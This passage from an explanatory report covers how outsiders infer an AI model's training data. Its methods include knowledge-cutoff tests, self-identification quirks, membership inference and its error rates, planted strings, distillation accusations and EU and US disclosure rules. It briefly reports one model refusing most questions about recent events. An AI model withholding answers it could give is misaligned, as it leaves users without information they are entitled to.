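A model that repeatedly recognises an obscure writer has therefore probably trained on much of that person's work. But it need not have trained on the test text itself. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public. It presumably recognised the reviewers' style, interests or opinions from their published writing.

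### Captions, watermarks and producer tags

A model's habits with audio and images can suggest what kind of source it was trained on, even when the developer has confirmed nothing. OpenAI's speech-to-text model Whisper sometimes transcribes silence as "Thanks for watching". The phrase is typical of online video captions, often over closing music, so captioned videos are the likely source.

Stable Diffusion, an image generator, has produced pictures with a distorted Getty Images watermark. Getty puts this watermark on millions of preview images, so a model can learn it without memorising any single photograph. Its appearance in generated pictures is strong evidence that the training data included Getty's previews, but weaker evidence that the developer copied them from Getty's own site, because other websites also display them.

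Producer tags are short spoken or sung signatures that some music producers add to their tracks. A music generator could learn a tag because it recurs across many songs. A distinctive tag in generated music would suggest that the model had trained on that producer's work, but it wouldn't show which songs were used or where the developer got them.

### Dating a model's knowledge

Developers usually give one knowledge cutoff for a whole model. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed that the real picture can differ from one source to another. They define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that best matches what the model learned. For Wikipedia, they estimated it as follows:

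1. Take about 5,000 of the most frequently edited articles and collect a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and average the rest.
4. Find the month with the lowest average, which is the effective cutoff.

They tested this on open models so that they could compare the results with the training data.

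| Models | Date of the Wikipedia copy that developers added | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | None added | About January 2020 |

RedPajama's effective cutoff was more than three years too early because over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in its data were older versions. Most of these came from Common Crawl, where even recent archives contain many out-of-date pages. The developers' software for removing duplicates missed many copies with small differences, such as extra spaces or changed footnote numbers.

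FalconRW's developers excluded wikipedia.org from its training data, but the model still learned from copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites. So even if a model knows Wikipedia well, an outsider can't conclude that its developer collected pages from wikipedia.org.

The Pythia result was accurate because its dataset included the March 2020 copy three times, so that copy outweighed the older versions. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained without those repeats, its effective cutoff was earlier.

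They also tested *New York Times* articles, which each have one publication date, whereas Wikipedia pages are revised many times. For models whose web data ended in 2020, perplexity rose for articles from early 2020 onwards, as expected. A model's cutoff can thus be accurate for news but misleading for pages that people keep rewriting.

### Dating closed models with questions

Perplexity requires token probabilities, which most leading closed models no longer provide. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues used questions about news events instead. They had DeepSeek's V3 model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles. They then checked them by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could reliably have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death. The questions cover 2021 to 2025, with about seven for each week. DeepSeek V3 also scored each tested model's answers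 from 0 to 2.

Software then looked for dates when the average score changed suddenly. It divides the scores into periods so that the scores in each period are close to that period's average, and it adds a penalty for each division. For example, the invented scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 have an average of 1, and their squared distances from it add up to 6. Dividing the list in the middle gives averages of 1.75 and 0.25, and the squared distances then add up to 1.5. Adding a penalty of 2 for the division brings the total to 3.5, which is still below 6, so the software reports a change after the fourth question.

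| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Detected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March and June 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | June 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

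Asking a model for its own training cutoff is unreliable. The answer from gpt-oss-120b was September 2021, almost three years too early. OpenAI gave that date as the cutoff for GPT-3.5, so the newer model may have learned it from text about, or written by, older versions of ChatGPT. One answer from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was also September 2021.

The two changes for Claude Sonnet 4 are harder to explain. Its average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a limited amount of newer text.

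Their other results make that explanation doubtful. At least eleven models from nine developers, including Meta, Mistral, Amazon and Moonshot, had their first detected change on 19 or 26 February 2023. So many companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same week. The questions may have become harder then, or the web data available to all the companies may have contained less about later events.

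Refusals also affect the scores. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 29% of questions from the first period, 47% from the second and 95% from the third. Developers can train a model to refuse questions about recent events even if its pretraining data covered them, so a fall in the score may reflect that later training.

The wording of a question also affects how up to date a model looks. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 reform of its administrative areas. Most of the models that knew about the reform still gave the old answer to a plain question, though they would have looked up to date if the question had named the reform. On one set of questions, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time when the prompt contained no date. Text about the old areas is far more common, so a model may default to the old answer even if its training data extends past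 the reform.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports a similar problem with facts that change regularly. When asked about 18 such facts in three ways each, the small open OLMo 2 models gave answers that did not clearly indicate one year. An outsider needs many questions, asked in several ways, to estimate a cutoff. Even then, a correct answer about a late event is better evidence than a wrong one, because a model can't know about an unpredictable event before it happens.

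### What a model writes without a topic

Another approach is to give a model no topic and see what it writes. In theory, this could reveal the data mixture. If 10% of the documents in pretraining were recipes, a model that had learned the mixture perfectly would write a recipe about 10% of the time.

Jack Morris, a machine-learning researcher, sampled OpenAI's gpt-oss without prompts in August 2025 and got mostly mathematics and code. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) later compared several model families using very short, neutral inputs. For gpt-oss, 27.1% of the output was about programming and 24.6% was mathematical, often at an advanced level. Llama's most frequent subject was literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek often produced religious text, and Qwen often produced multiple-choice questions.

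The gpt-oss result is consistent with OpenAI's statement that the pretraining text focused on science, coding and general knowledge. But it doesn't mean that half of that text was mathematics and code. Post-training changes what a model is likely to write, and reasoning models are trained heavily on mathematical and coding problems with answers that software can check. Qwen's multiple-choice questions could likewise come from exam-style exercises added late in training.

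Outsiders could separate the two effects by sampling the same model before and after post-training, but OpenAI published only the post-trained versions of gpt-oss. Kwon and Zou also found that the output often broke down into repeated phrases, which makes topic shares an even less reliable guide to the original documents.

A company's own instructions to a closed model may also influence what it generates, even when the user supplies no topic. Free generation is therefore better for finding habits to investigate than for estimating proportions in the training data.

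### Models that give another company's name

Models sometimes name a rival as their developer. *Just Ask* (2026) found this in 11 of 41 models, some of which gave different names when asked in different ways.

| Developer named by the model | Actual developers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | AllenAI, Arcee, ByteDance, Morph, StepFun |
| DeepSeek | Arcee, Prime Intellect, StepFun, TNG Tech |
| Anthropic | AllenAI, ByteDance, Mistral, Prime Intellect |
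| Others | Baidu, ByteDance |

When a model identifies itself as a rival's model, one explanation is distillation, or training on the rival's outputs. If those outputs include "I am ChatGPT", the new model may learn to say the same. But people have posted huge numbers of chatbot conversations online, so a developer could collect the same sentence by accident while crawling the web. A model built on another company's open weights may also keep the original model's name.

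Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it and sent a user to an OpenAI page for programmers. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) reports that iFlytek attributed the similarities to a common dataset that included links to OpenAI. The paper also describes Google's Gemini-Pro claiming, when asked in Chinese, to be Baidu's Wenxin. Chinese web pages containing Wenxin's answers could explain that claim even if Google never planned to copy Baidu's model.

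Models may invent some of the wrong names they give for themselves or their developers. Baidu's ERNIE said its developer was "OpenCore AI", which looks more like an invention than a trace of a well-known rival. Even GPT-4 has identified itself as GPT-3.

The test also misses deliberate distillation. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) scored models on how readily they gave inconsistent accounts of their identity. Microsoft built Phi-4 with the help of GPT outputs, but the model did not get the highest score. The researchers think Microsoft had carefully cleaned the data about the model's identity. A company that wants to hide distillation can delete every answer that contains a rival's name.

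### Similar writing styles

A model's style is harder to remove from training data than its name. Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 companies and asked leading models which company's model had written each one. Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon were right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but their accuracy for the other eight companies was at most 35%. The models usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 for GPT.

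Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason. Unfamiliarity could also contribute, because a model trained on little of Kimi's writing may name the closest style in its training data. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why the wrong answers for Kimi and Qwen point to different companies, so Kimi and Qwen probably resemble different rivals. The resemblance could come from deliberate distillation, from training on AI-written web pages, or from similar choices about how an assistant should write.

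Timing could help separate these explanations. If a new model shares an unusual habit that first appeared in a rival's model a few weeks earlier, the habit had little time to spread through web data. The rival could also plant distinctive answers in replies to suspicious accounts and check whether a later model repeats them. Since those answers would not be on the public web, a match would be much better evidence of distillation than a general similarity in style.

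### The distillation accusations of 2026

In July 2026, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 for its new Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

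The tests Desai and colleagues published in December add some support because they found that K3's writing resembles Claude's. The tests can't show that Moonshot used Fable 5 in particular, or that it obtained the text through Anthropic's service.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used the material to train its R1 and V3 models, and Alibaba used it to improve Qwen.

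The agencies mostly describe how the companies got access, which was through APIs, cloud providers and resellers, proxy services that hid where customers were, and premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers. Such details would normally come from account and network records, not from studying what the Chinese models write. The agencies' summary gives conclusions but not the records, so outsiders can't check how the agencies linked particular accounts to particular companies.

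Models' claims about their own identity would have predicted these accusations poorly. Of the six companies the agencies named, only StepFun is also among the developers whose models gave a rival's name in *Just Ask*. That list also includes AllenAI and Mistral, which the agencies did not accuse.

Account records can show that a company sent a million questions to Claude, but the company might have used the answers to compare products or test its own model. Proving distillation requires evidence that the answers went into training. Planted answers that reappear in the new model could provide that evidence without access to the company's training files, though the agencies allege that the Chinese companies already check the replies they collect for such countermeasures. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from those files or from people who worked on the model.

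## How often would such inferences be wrong?

To measure how often a test wrongly indicates that a model was trained on a disputed text, a researcher needs a control model trained the same way but without that text. Outsiders don't have this for a closed model. They don't know the rest of the training data or exactly how the model was trained, and even if they did, they could rarely afford to train a large model again.

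Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, conclude that membership inference can't prove that a closed model trained on a given text. To convince a judge, an author must show both that the model predicts the text unusually well and that it probably wouldn't have done so if the developer had left the text out of the training data.

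They imagine a developer who collects the text and then flips a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The false positive rate is the probability that the test flags the text when the developer has deleted it. Measuring that rate would require training many models without the text. In practice, testers take the one model that exists and measure the share of other unused texts that the test flags, which can give a very different answer. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain poem would score high on it through chance differences in training, while none would score high on the comparison poems. The tester would measure a false positive rate of zero, but the true rate for this poem is 50%.

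### Why substitutes for the control fall short

The usual substitute is text published after the training cutoff. To keep it similar to the older text, some researchers compare texts from the month before the cutoff with texts from the month after. This method can only test text from the month before the cutoff, and it can miss a source that the developer did use. If a developer last copied a collection of scientific papers a year before its overall cutoff, the final month's papers are not in the training data, although thousands of older ones are.

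Unpublished drafts, which Maini and colleagues suggested as comparison texts for their test of whole datasets, have a less obvious flaw, which is that publishing a text changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A developer could delete every excerpt from the novels, train on Wikipedia and fan sites, and still get a model that assigns a much higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne". Comparing the published novel with a version that used the other name would then wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the book.

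Tokenizers are a partial exception, because an outsider can afford to train shadow tokenizers, as Tong and colleagues did. But the outsider still has to guess the rest of the developer's data, so the control is only approximate.

### Benchmarks that a search for dates can beat

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how badly a poor comparison can mislead. They took eight collections that researchers had used to evaluate membership tests and tried to separate members from non-members without consulting any model. Their simple classifiers, which looked only at features such as words and dates, beat the best published test on all eight. These are five of the results:

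| Collection | Measure | Best published test | Classifier that ignores the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Scientific papers, all earlier ones against one later month | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
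| Scientific papers, neighbouring months | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

In WikiMIA, the members are articles about events from before 2017 and the non-members are from after the start of 2023. Checking whether the latest date in an article fell before 2023 found 52.3% of the members. For the scientific papers, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This found 10.6% of members with no false positives.

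The terms used in papers can change within a month. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to a computer-vision conference.

The test of pirated books on GPT-3 took its threshold from the BookMIA collection. Word counts alone separated BookMIA's old books from its new ones better than GPT-3's probabilities did. Das and colleagues' classifier still had an AUC of 0.803 when no author appeared in both its training and test sets. A high score on such a collection can't count as evidence that the GPT-3 test detected memorisation, though it may have detected some.

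### Results in fairer comparisons

The Pile has a randomly held-out test set, so its training and test texts come from the same sources and dates. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) used this split to evaluate five membership tests, including Min-K% Prob, on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code, where the best result was about 0.72.

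One proposed reason is that a single text leaves only a faint trace among so much training data. Another is that documents left out of the training data share a lot of wording with those in it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in an unused Wikipedia article also appeared in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in unused GitHub code.

The overlap also makes it less clear what membership means. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in texts that the models had trained on, the tests classified the edited versions as non-members with high confidence, though an author would still regard a lightly edited copy of a novel as a copy.

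Those five tests use little compute, so stronger ones might work better. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tried one of the strongest available, called LiRA. Like the method of Shokri and colleagues, it compares the target with models trained with and without the text. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 such models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. For models trained once on an amount of data typical for their size, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest it was 0.553. Repetition made the test more accurate, and the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 when a model with 140 million weights went through its data ten times.

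Even among the 1,000 candidate texts that LiRA ranked highest for one model, 287 were not members, compared with half of all the candidates. Many individual verdicts could also flip if the model were trained on the same data in a different order. These figures don't directly give an error rate for a model the size of GPT-6 Astra, because larger models memorise more, and no outsider could run LiRA on such a model anyway.

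*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger open models, with up to 32 billion weights. It matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality, until a classifier using only the words could tell them apart no better than chance. The best of 18 tests had an average AUC of 0.68. It was one of the simplest, comparing the text's probability with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Deliberately mismatching the two groups moved the AUC of some tests by as much as 0.42, far more than the 0.18 by which the best test beat chance.

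### An experiment with a real control

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that had the missing control. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo 2 models and the order in which it is used. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for the model with 1 billion weights, replacing 0.135% of the text with documents of their own. They drew these from 7,814 pairs, nearly all matched by source, length and difficulty, and chose at random which document of each pair to insert. The control was the institute's original model, which was otherwise trained on the same text in the same order.

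Training left a clear trace, on average, of documents that were new to the model and inserted once. In 85.4% of pairs, the inserted document's probability rose more than its partner's. But at a 1% false positive rate, comparison with the control identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents, or 8.8% after adjusting for the noise in each document's score. Tests that did not use a second model had AUCs below 0.57.

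With a separate threshold for each source, the unadjusted test detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Repetition made papers much easier to detect. The test found about 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These last figures are rough because each is based on about 100 pairs.

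The experiment also measured an error that would go undetected in a closed model. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted into the training data became more predictable too, because the model had trained on similar papers. This effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of inserting a particular paper. An auditor without comparison papers from the same field would mistake training on similar papers for training on the papers being tested. When the researchers compared 13 papers they had never inserted with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly indicated in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers.

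With well-matched documents, however, the same number was enough to detect real training. Thirteen pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Replacing the control with the version of the model from before this stage raised the number needed to 87 pairs. Replacing it with a model retrained on the same data in a different order raised the number to 14, but that option requires the developer's data.

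Rezaei and Liu had already pointed out in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) how an accused company could exploit this kind of error. The company could run the auditor's test on texts that closely resemble its training data but were not part of it. If the test flagged those too, a judge would have little reason to trust it.

### What a positive result is worth

Even a test with a known false positive rate can produce mostly false accusations if the developer trained on few of the candidates. Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 works with a test that finds 34.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, the rates Tong and colleagues reported for websites and a large tokenizer.

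| Works the developer used | Used works flagged | Unused works flagged | Chance that a flagged work was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,730 | 50 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 346 | 90 | 79% |
| 100 | 35 | 99 | 26% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The publisher doesn't know which row applies. If it publicises 100 flagged titles, all of them could be false alarms. With the 3.8% detection rate from the OLMo 2 experiment, the chances in the first three rows fall to 79%, 30% and 4%.

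The number of flagged works is more informative than the list of their titles. In the third row, the test flags about 134 works. If errors on different works were independent, chance would produce that many flags less than once in a thousand tries. The publisher would then have good evidence that the developer used some of its works but poor evidence about any particular one. However, the publisher would have to know the false positive rate very accurately. If the true rate were 1.34% instead of 1%, the test would flag about 134 works even if the developer had used none.

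A stricter threshold would help only if the publisher could show how strict it was. If the developer used one in a hundred works, the publisher would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%, without detecting fewer of the used works, to be 97% sure that a flagged work was used. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, it would have to test about 30,000 comparable works that the developer certainly did not use and get no false positives.

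Sometimes the publisher can avoid the problem by asking about the whole collection. A developer that crawled a news site probably took many of its articles, so the publisher can pool the evidence across articles. The publisher still needs a valid comparison, which it can create by adding something random to the articles before publishing them.

### Planting random strings

A publisher could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of its web pages, where readers won't see it but a crawler will collect it. Later, it checks how probable the model finds the real number compared with other numbers that it could have chosen. If the model never trained on the pages, the real number has no special status and is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If it comes k-th out of N candidates, the probability of such a good rank by luck is at most

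k / N

The probability that the real number would rank first among 1,000 candidates by chance is 0.1%, and the probability that it would rank in the top ten is 1%. The publisher can make a false alarm as unlikely as it wants by adding more candidates, which are easy to invent. The calculation requires neither a second model nor knowledge of the developer's data. A model may happen to favour certain numbers, but the publisher is unlikely to have picked one of them.

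Zhang and colleagues accept this method if the publisher chose the string at random and the string doesn't influence what anyone else writes. They also accept long verbatim reproduction as evidence. Their third option is for the publisher to write text with a slight, secretly chosen preference for certain words, which a model trained on the text may pick up. They cite evidence that this works when as little as 5% of the training text has this preference, but few publishers could supply 5% of a large model's pretraining data.

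*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) developed the random-string method for collections of documents. The publisher adds the same string to every document, which gives the model many chances to learn it. Another version replaces some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. The text looks the same to a reader, but a word that was one token may become three or four.

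The researchers couldn't plant strings in a large commercial model, so they looked for random strings already there. Programmers often post hashes, random-looking codes that software computes from files. In BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights and largely public training data, hashes that occurred more than about 90 times were reliably detectable. One 128-character hash that occurred only 12 times scored ten standard deviations away from the average for random strings.

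Smaller models need far more repetition before a passage can be detected. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues inserted invented passages into public-domain books and added the books to the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Passages repeated 100 times within a book were undetectable. Passages of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.748, and the stranger ones were easier to detect.

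A thousand repetitions of 100 tokens come to 100,000 tokens, about as long as the average book in the experiment. That is too much repetition to print in a novel, although a website could hide it. BLOOM probably needed fewer repetitions because it is more than a hundred times larger and was trained on roughly a tenth as much text. Hashes are also more unusual than most of the invented passages, which a language model wrote.

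These methods can't test text that its owner published unmarked. The owner made no random choice before publication, so there are no equally likely alternatives to compare with the real text. An author can add a string to a new edition, but the string can only reveal later crawls that collect that edition.

Wei and colleagues' tests also need logprobs, which the leading closed models no longer return. A publisher could instead ask the model to write out the publisher's nine-digit number. A random guess would have a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, so a correct answer would be excellent evidence. But a model has to memorise a number much more thoroughly to write it out than to assign it a slightly higher probability than other numbers.

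### Testing the order of a dataset

Some datasets contain a random marker that nobody added deliberately. If someone shuffled the questions in an exam for AI models before publishing it, the published order is one of an enormous number of equally likely orders. A model that was not trained on the file would assign that order a higher probability than another only by chance.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) used this to check whether models had trained on the exams used to evaluate them. Its basic test shuffles the questions many times and ranks the published order among the shuffled ones by probability, so the k/N formula applies. With 100 shuffles, the lowest possible result is 1/101, or about 1%. Reaching one in a billion would take a billion shuffles.

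A second version avoids this limit. It cuts the dataset into about 50 pieces and, for each piece, measures how much more probable the published order is than the average shuffled one. A standard statistical test checks whether the average difference is above zero. Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on ten exams, repeating each between 1 and 100 times. The second version produced p-values close to zero for every exam repeated at least ten times, including a p-value of about 2 in 100 billion for one exam. It sometimes detected exams that appeared only twice. When they applied it to four public models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

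*MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same approach with a strict threshold of 0.001 and got a very different result, flagging every open model it tested except one version of Gemma. The models may have trained on the test datasets, but some of those datasets may also not be in random order. One of them, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, a model could assign the published order a higher probability because neighbouring questions share a subject, even if it never trained on the file. Shuffling a dataset before publication removes this doubt.

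The same problem rules out the test for most books and articles. Every model should assign a higher probability to a novel's chapters in the right order, because that order makes sense.

### Can several weak tests make a strong one?

Two tests can give much stronger evidence than one, but only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the publisher with 10,000 works, 100 of which the developer used, runs two tests that each flag 34.6% of used works and 1% of unused ones. If the tests are independent, both will flag about 12 used works and one unused work, so the chance that a flagged work was used rises from 26% with one test to 92% with both. If both tests flag exactly the same works, the chance stays at 26%. If the second test wrongly flags even a tenth of the unused works that the first does, the chance is about 55%.

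Quotations from famous books can cause errors in inferences from most of the artifacts. A model that learned a book only from quotations still assigns its text higher probabilities, fills in missing names more accurately and picks out the real passage more often. Quotations can also put a character's unusual name into a tokenizer's vocabulary. All four signs could therefore point to a book that the developer never had in full. Some artifacts also aren't independent. GPT-4o and GPT-5 share a tokenizer, so finding the same odd token in both counts as only one observation.

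Scores computed from the same probabilities have even more in common. In the OLMo 2 experiment, adding Min-K% Prob to the comparison with the control raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.816, but the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate rose only from 3.8% to 5.0%. Adding a newer variant of the same score reduced the AUC to 0.665.

Membership scores and verbatim reproduction may complement each other better. Hayes and colleagues found no relationship between how strongly LiRA identified a text as training data and how easily the model would reproduce it. Of the 713 training texts that LiRA ranked highest, even the most easily reproduced would take an outsider about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting it. This result came from a small model, and it doesn't show that the two methods make independent errors on texts that weren't used in training.

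Combining evidence is most useful when each piece addresses a different doubt. If a model reproduces an article that dozens of sites have copied, the output doesn't show where the developer got the article. If the model also recognises a random number that the publisher placed only on its own pages, the developer probably obtained those pages or a direct copy of them.

Anyone combining tests also has to report the tests that found nothing. Ten independent tests, each with a 1% false positive rate, have almost a 10% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Presenting only the positive result would make the evidence look about ten times stronger than it is.

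### How a developer could weaken the evidence

A developer that wanted to reveal less could act on each artifact separately.

| Evidence | What the developer could do | What outsiders could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Reuse an old one, build one from public data or keep it private | Token counts, if customers can see them |
| Logprobs | Stop returning them | Multiple-choice quizzes and missing-word tests |
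| Reproduced text | Refuse requests to continue a text, or block long matches | Short answers that show familiarity with the text |
| Planted strings | Delete repeated or random-looking text and convert lookalike letters back | Marks that vary from copy to copy |

Some of these steps have drawbacks. A tokenizer built from unrelated public data would encode the developer's own text less efficiently and could leave more glitch tokens. Hiding logprobs removes a feature that customers use. It also disables the usual form of the planted-string and order tests, and these are the tests with a valid false positive rate.

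Removing duplicates is easier, and developers already do it to improve their data. Duan and colleagues found that it makes it harder to detect whether a text was in the training data. Planted text is especially vulnerable because it depends on repetition. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting many slightly different versions of a passage, since software that looks for exact copies would miss them. A developer could also search for near-copies, but that would take more work.

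Blocking long matches hides memorised text without removing it from the model. Ordinary post-training also leaves most of the traces in place. When Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through the full official post-training for OLMo 2, 89% of the average effect of inserting a document remained.

Outsiders lose the same evidence from these steps whether or not the developer is trying to hide something. Companies remove duplicates to train better models, block long matches to avoid infringing copyright, and restrict logprobs partly to protect their weights.

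## Can this evidence hold a developer to account?

An outside test needs to be much more reliable to win damages in court than to persuade a regulator to ask questions. In either setting, the test is more useful if the developer has made a specific statement that it could contradict. Disclosure laws now require such statements, though developers have kept many of them vague.

### What developers have to publish

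The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe the official template as a six-page form in three parts, covering the model and the size of its data, the data's sources, and the handling of copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

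A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its global annual revenue, whichever is greater. But according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission does not plan to compare developers' summaries of their training data with the data itself. It can act on complaints or on alerts from a panel of independent scientists, so outside evidence has an official use.

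Developers must also keep confidential technical documentation that covers where the data came from and how they selected it. The AI Office can demand this documentation, so a complaint about a vague public answer could lead to the Office getting a more precise one.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, when they collected the data, and whether it contains copyrighted, licensed, personal or synthetic material. The law sets no penalty of its own. xAI sued to block it in December 2025, arguing that it would take the company's trade secrets without compensation and force it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

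The TRAIN Act, a bill reintroduced in the US Senate in July 2025, would go further than either law. It would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records if they believe in good faith that the developer used their work. If the developer refused, a court could presume that it had copied the work. Under such a law, a membership test with a modest error rate could be useful, since the owner would only need grounds for a good-faith belief.

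Orr objects that a list of datasets leaves out the practices, standards and reasons behind them. A developer could name every dataset without explaining why it kept one page and deleted another.

### What developers have published so far

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no training-data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The Phi-4 document's answer to whether Microsoft had used public data to train the model was that the company follows all relevant laws on personal information.

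More summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but don't have one. OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose embeddings outsiders used to study GPT-5, is among the 46. The list is preliminary, and a developer doesn't always need a separate summary for a model built on another of its models.

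The lab scores each summary on up to 242 points and converts the results into two grades.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
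| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The graders don't have the closed models' training data, so a precise but false answer could still score well.

The most important gap concerns websites. Under the template, developers should list the top 10% of crawled domain names, measured by the amount of content taken. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the specific sites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl without giving the version, although its archives are dated and searchable. If a publisher knew the version, it could look up which of its pages the archive contained, but not which of them survived the developer's filters.

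The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment led by Stanford researchers, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was one of the areas where companies disclosed least in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed the questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't mean that every developer became more secretive.

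### How the EU has used its powers

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules. The companies included developers that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions. A company that doesn't reply can receive a second request and then a fine. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or order the developer to take particular steps.

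The AI Office has opened a complaint tool for the public and a separate one for whistleblowers. An outside researcher can report that a model correctly describes events after its stated cutoff, while an employee can report what is in the developer's files. Employee reports are rarer, but they can settle questions about the data's source and the developer's conduct that no model output can.

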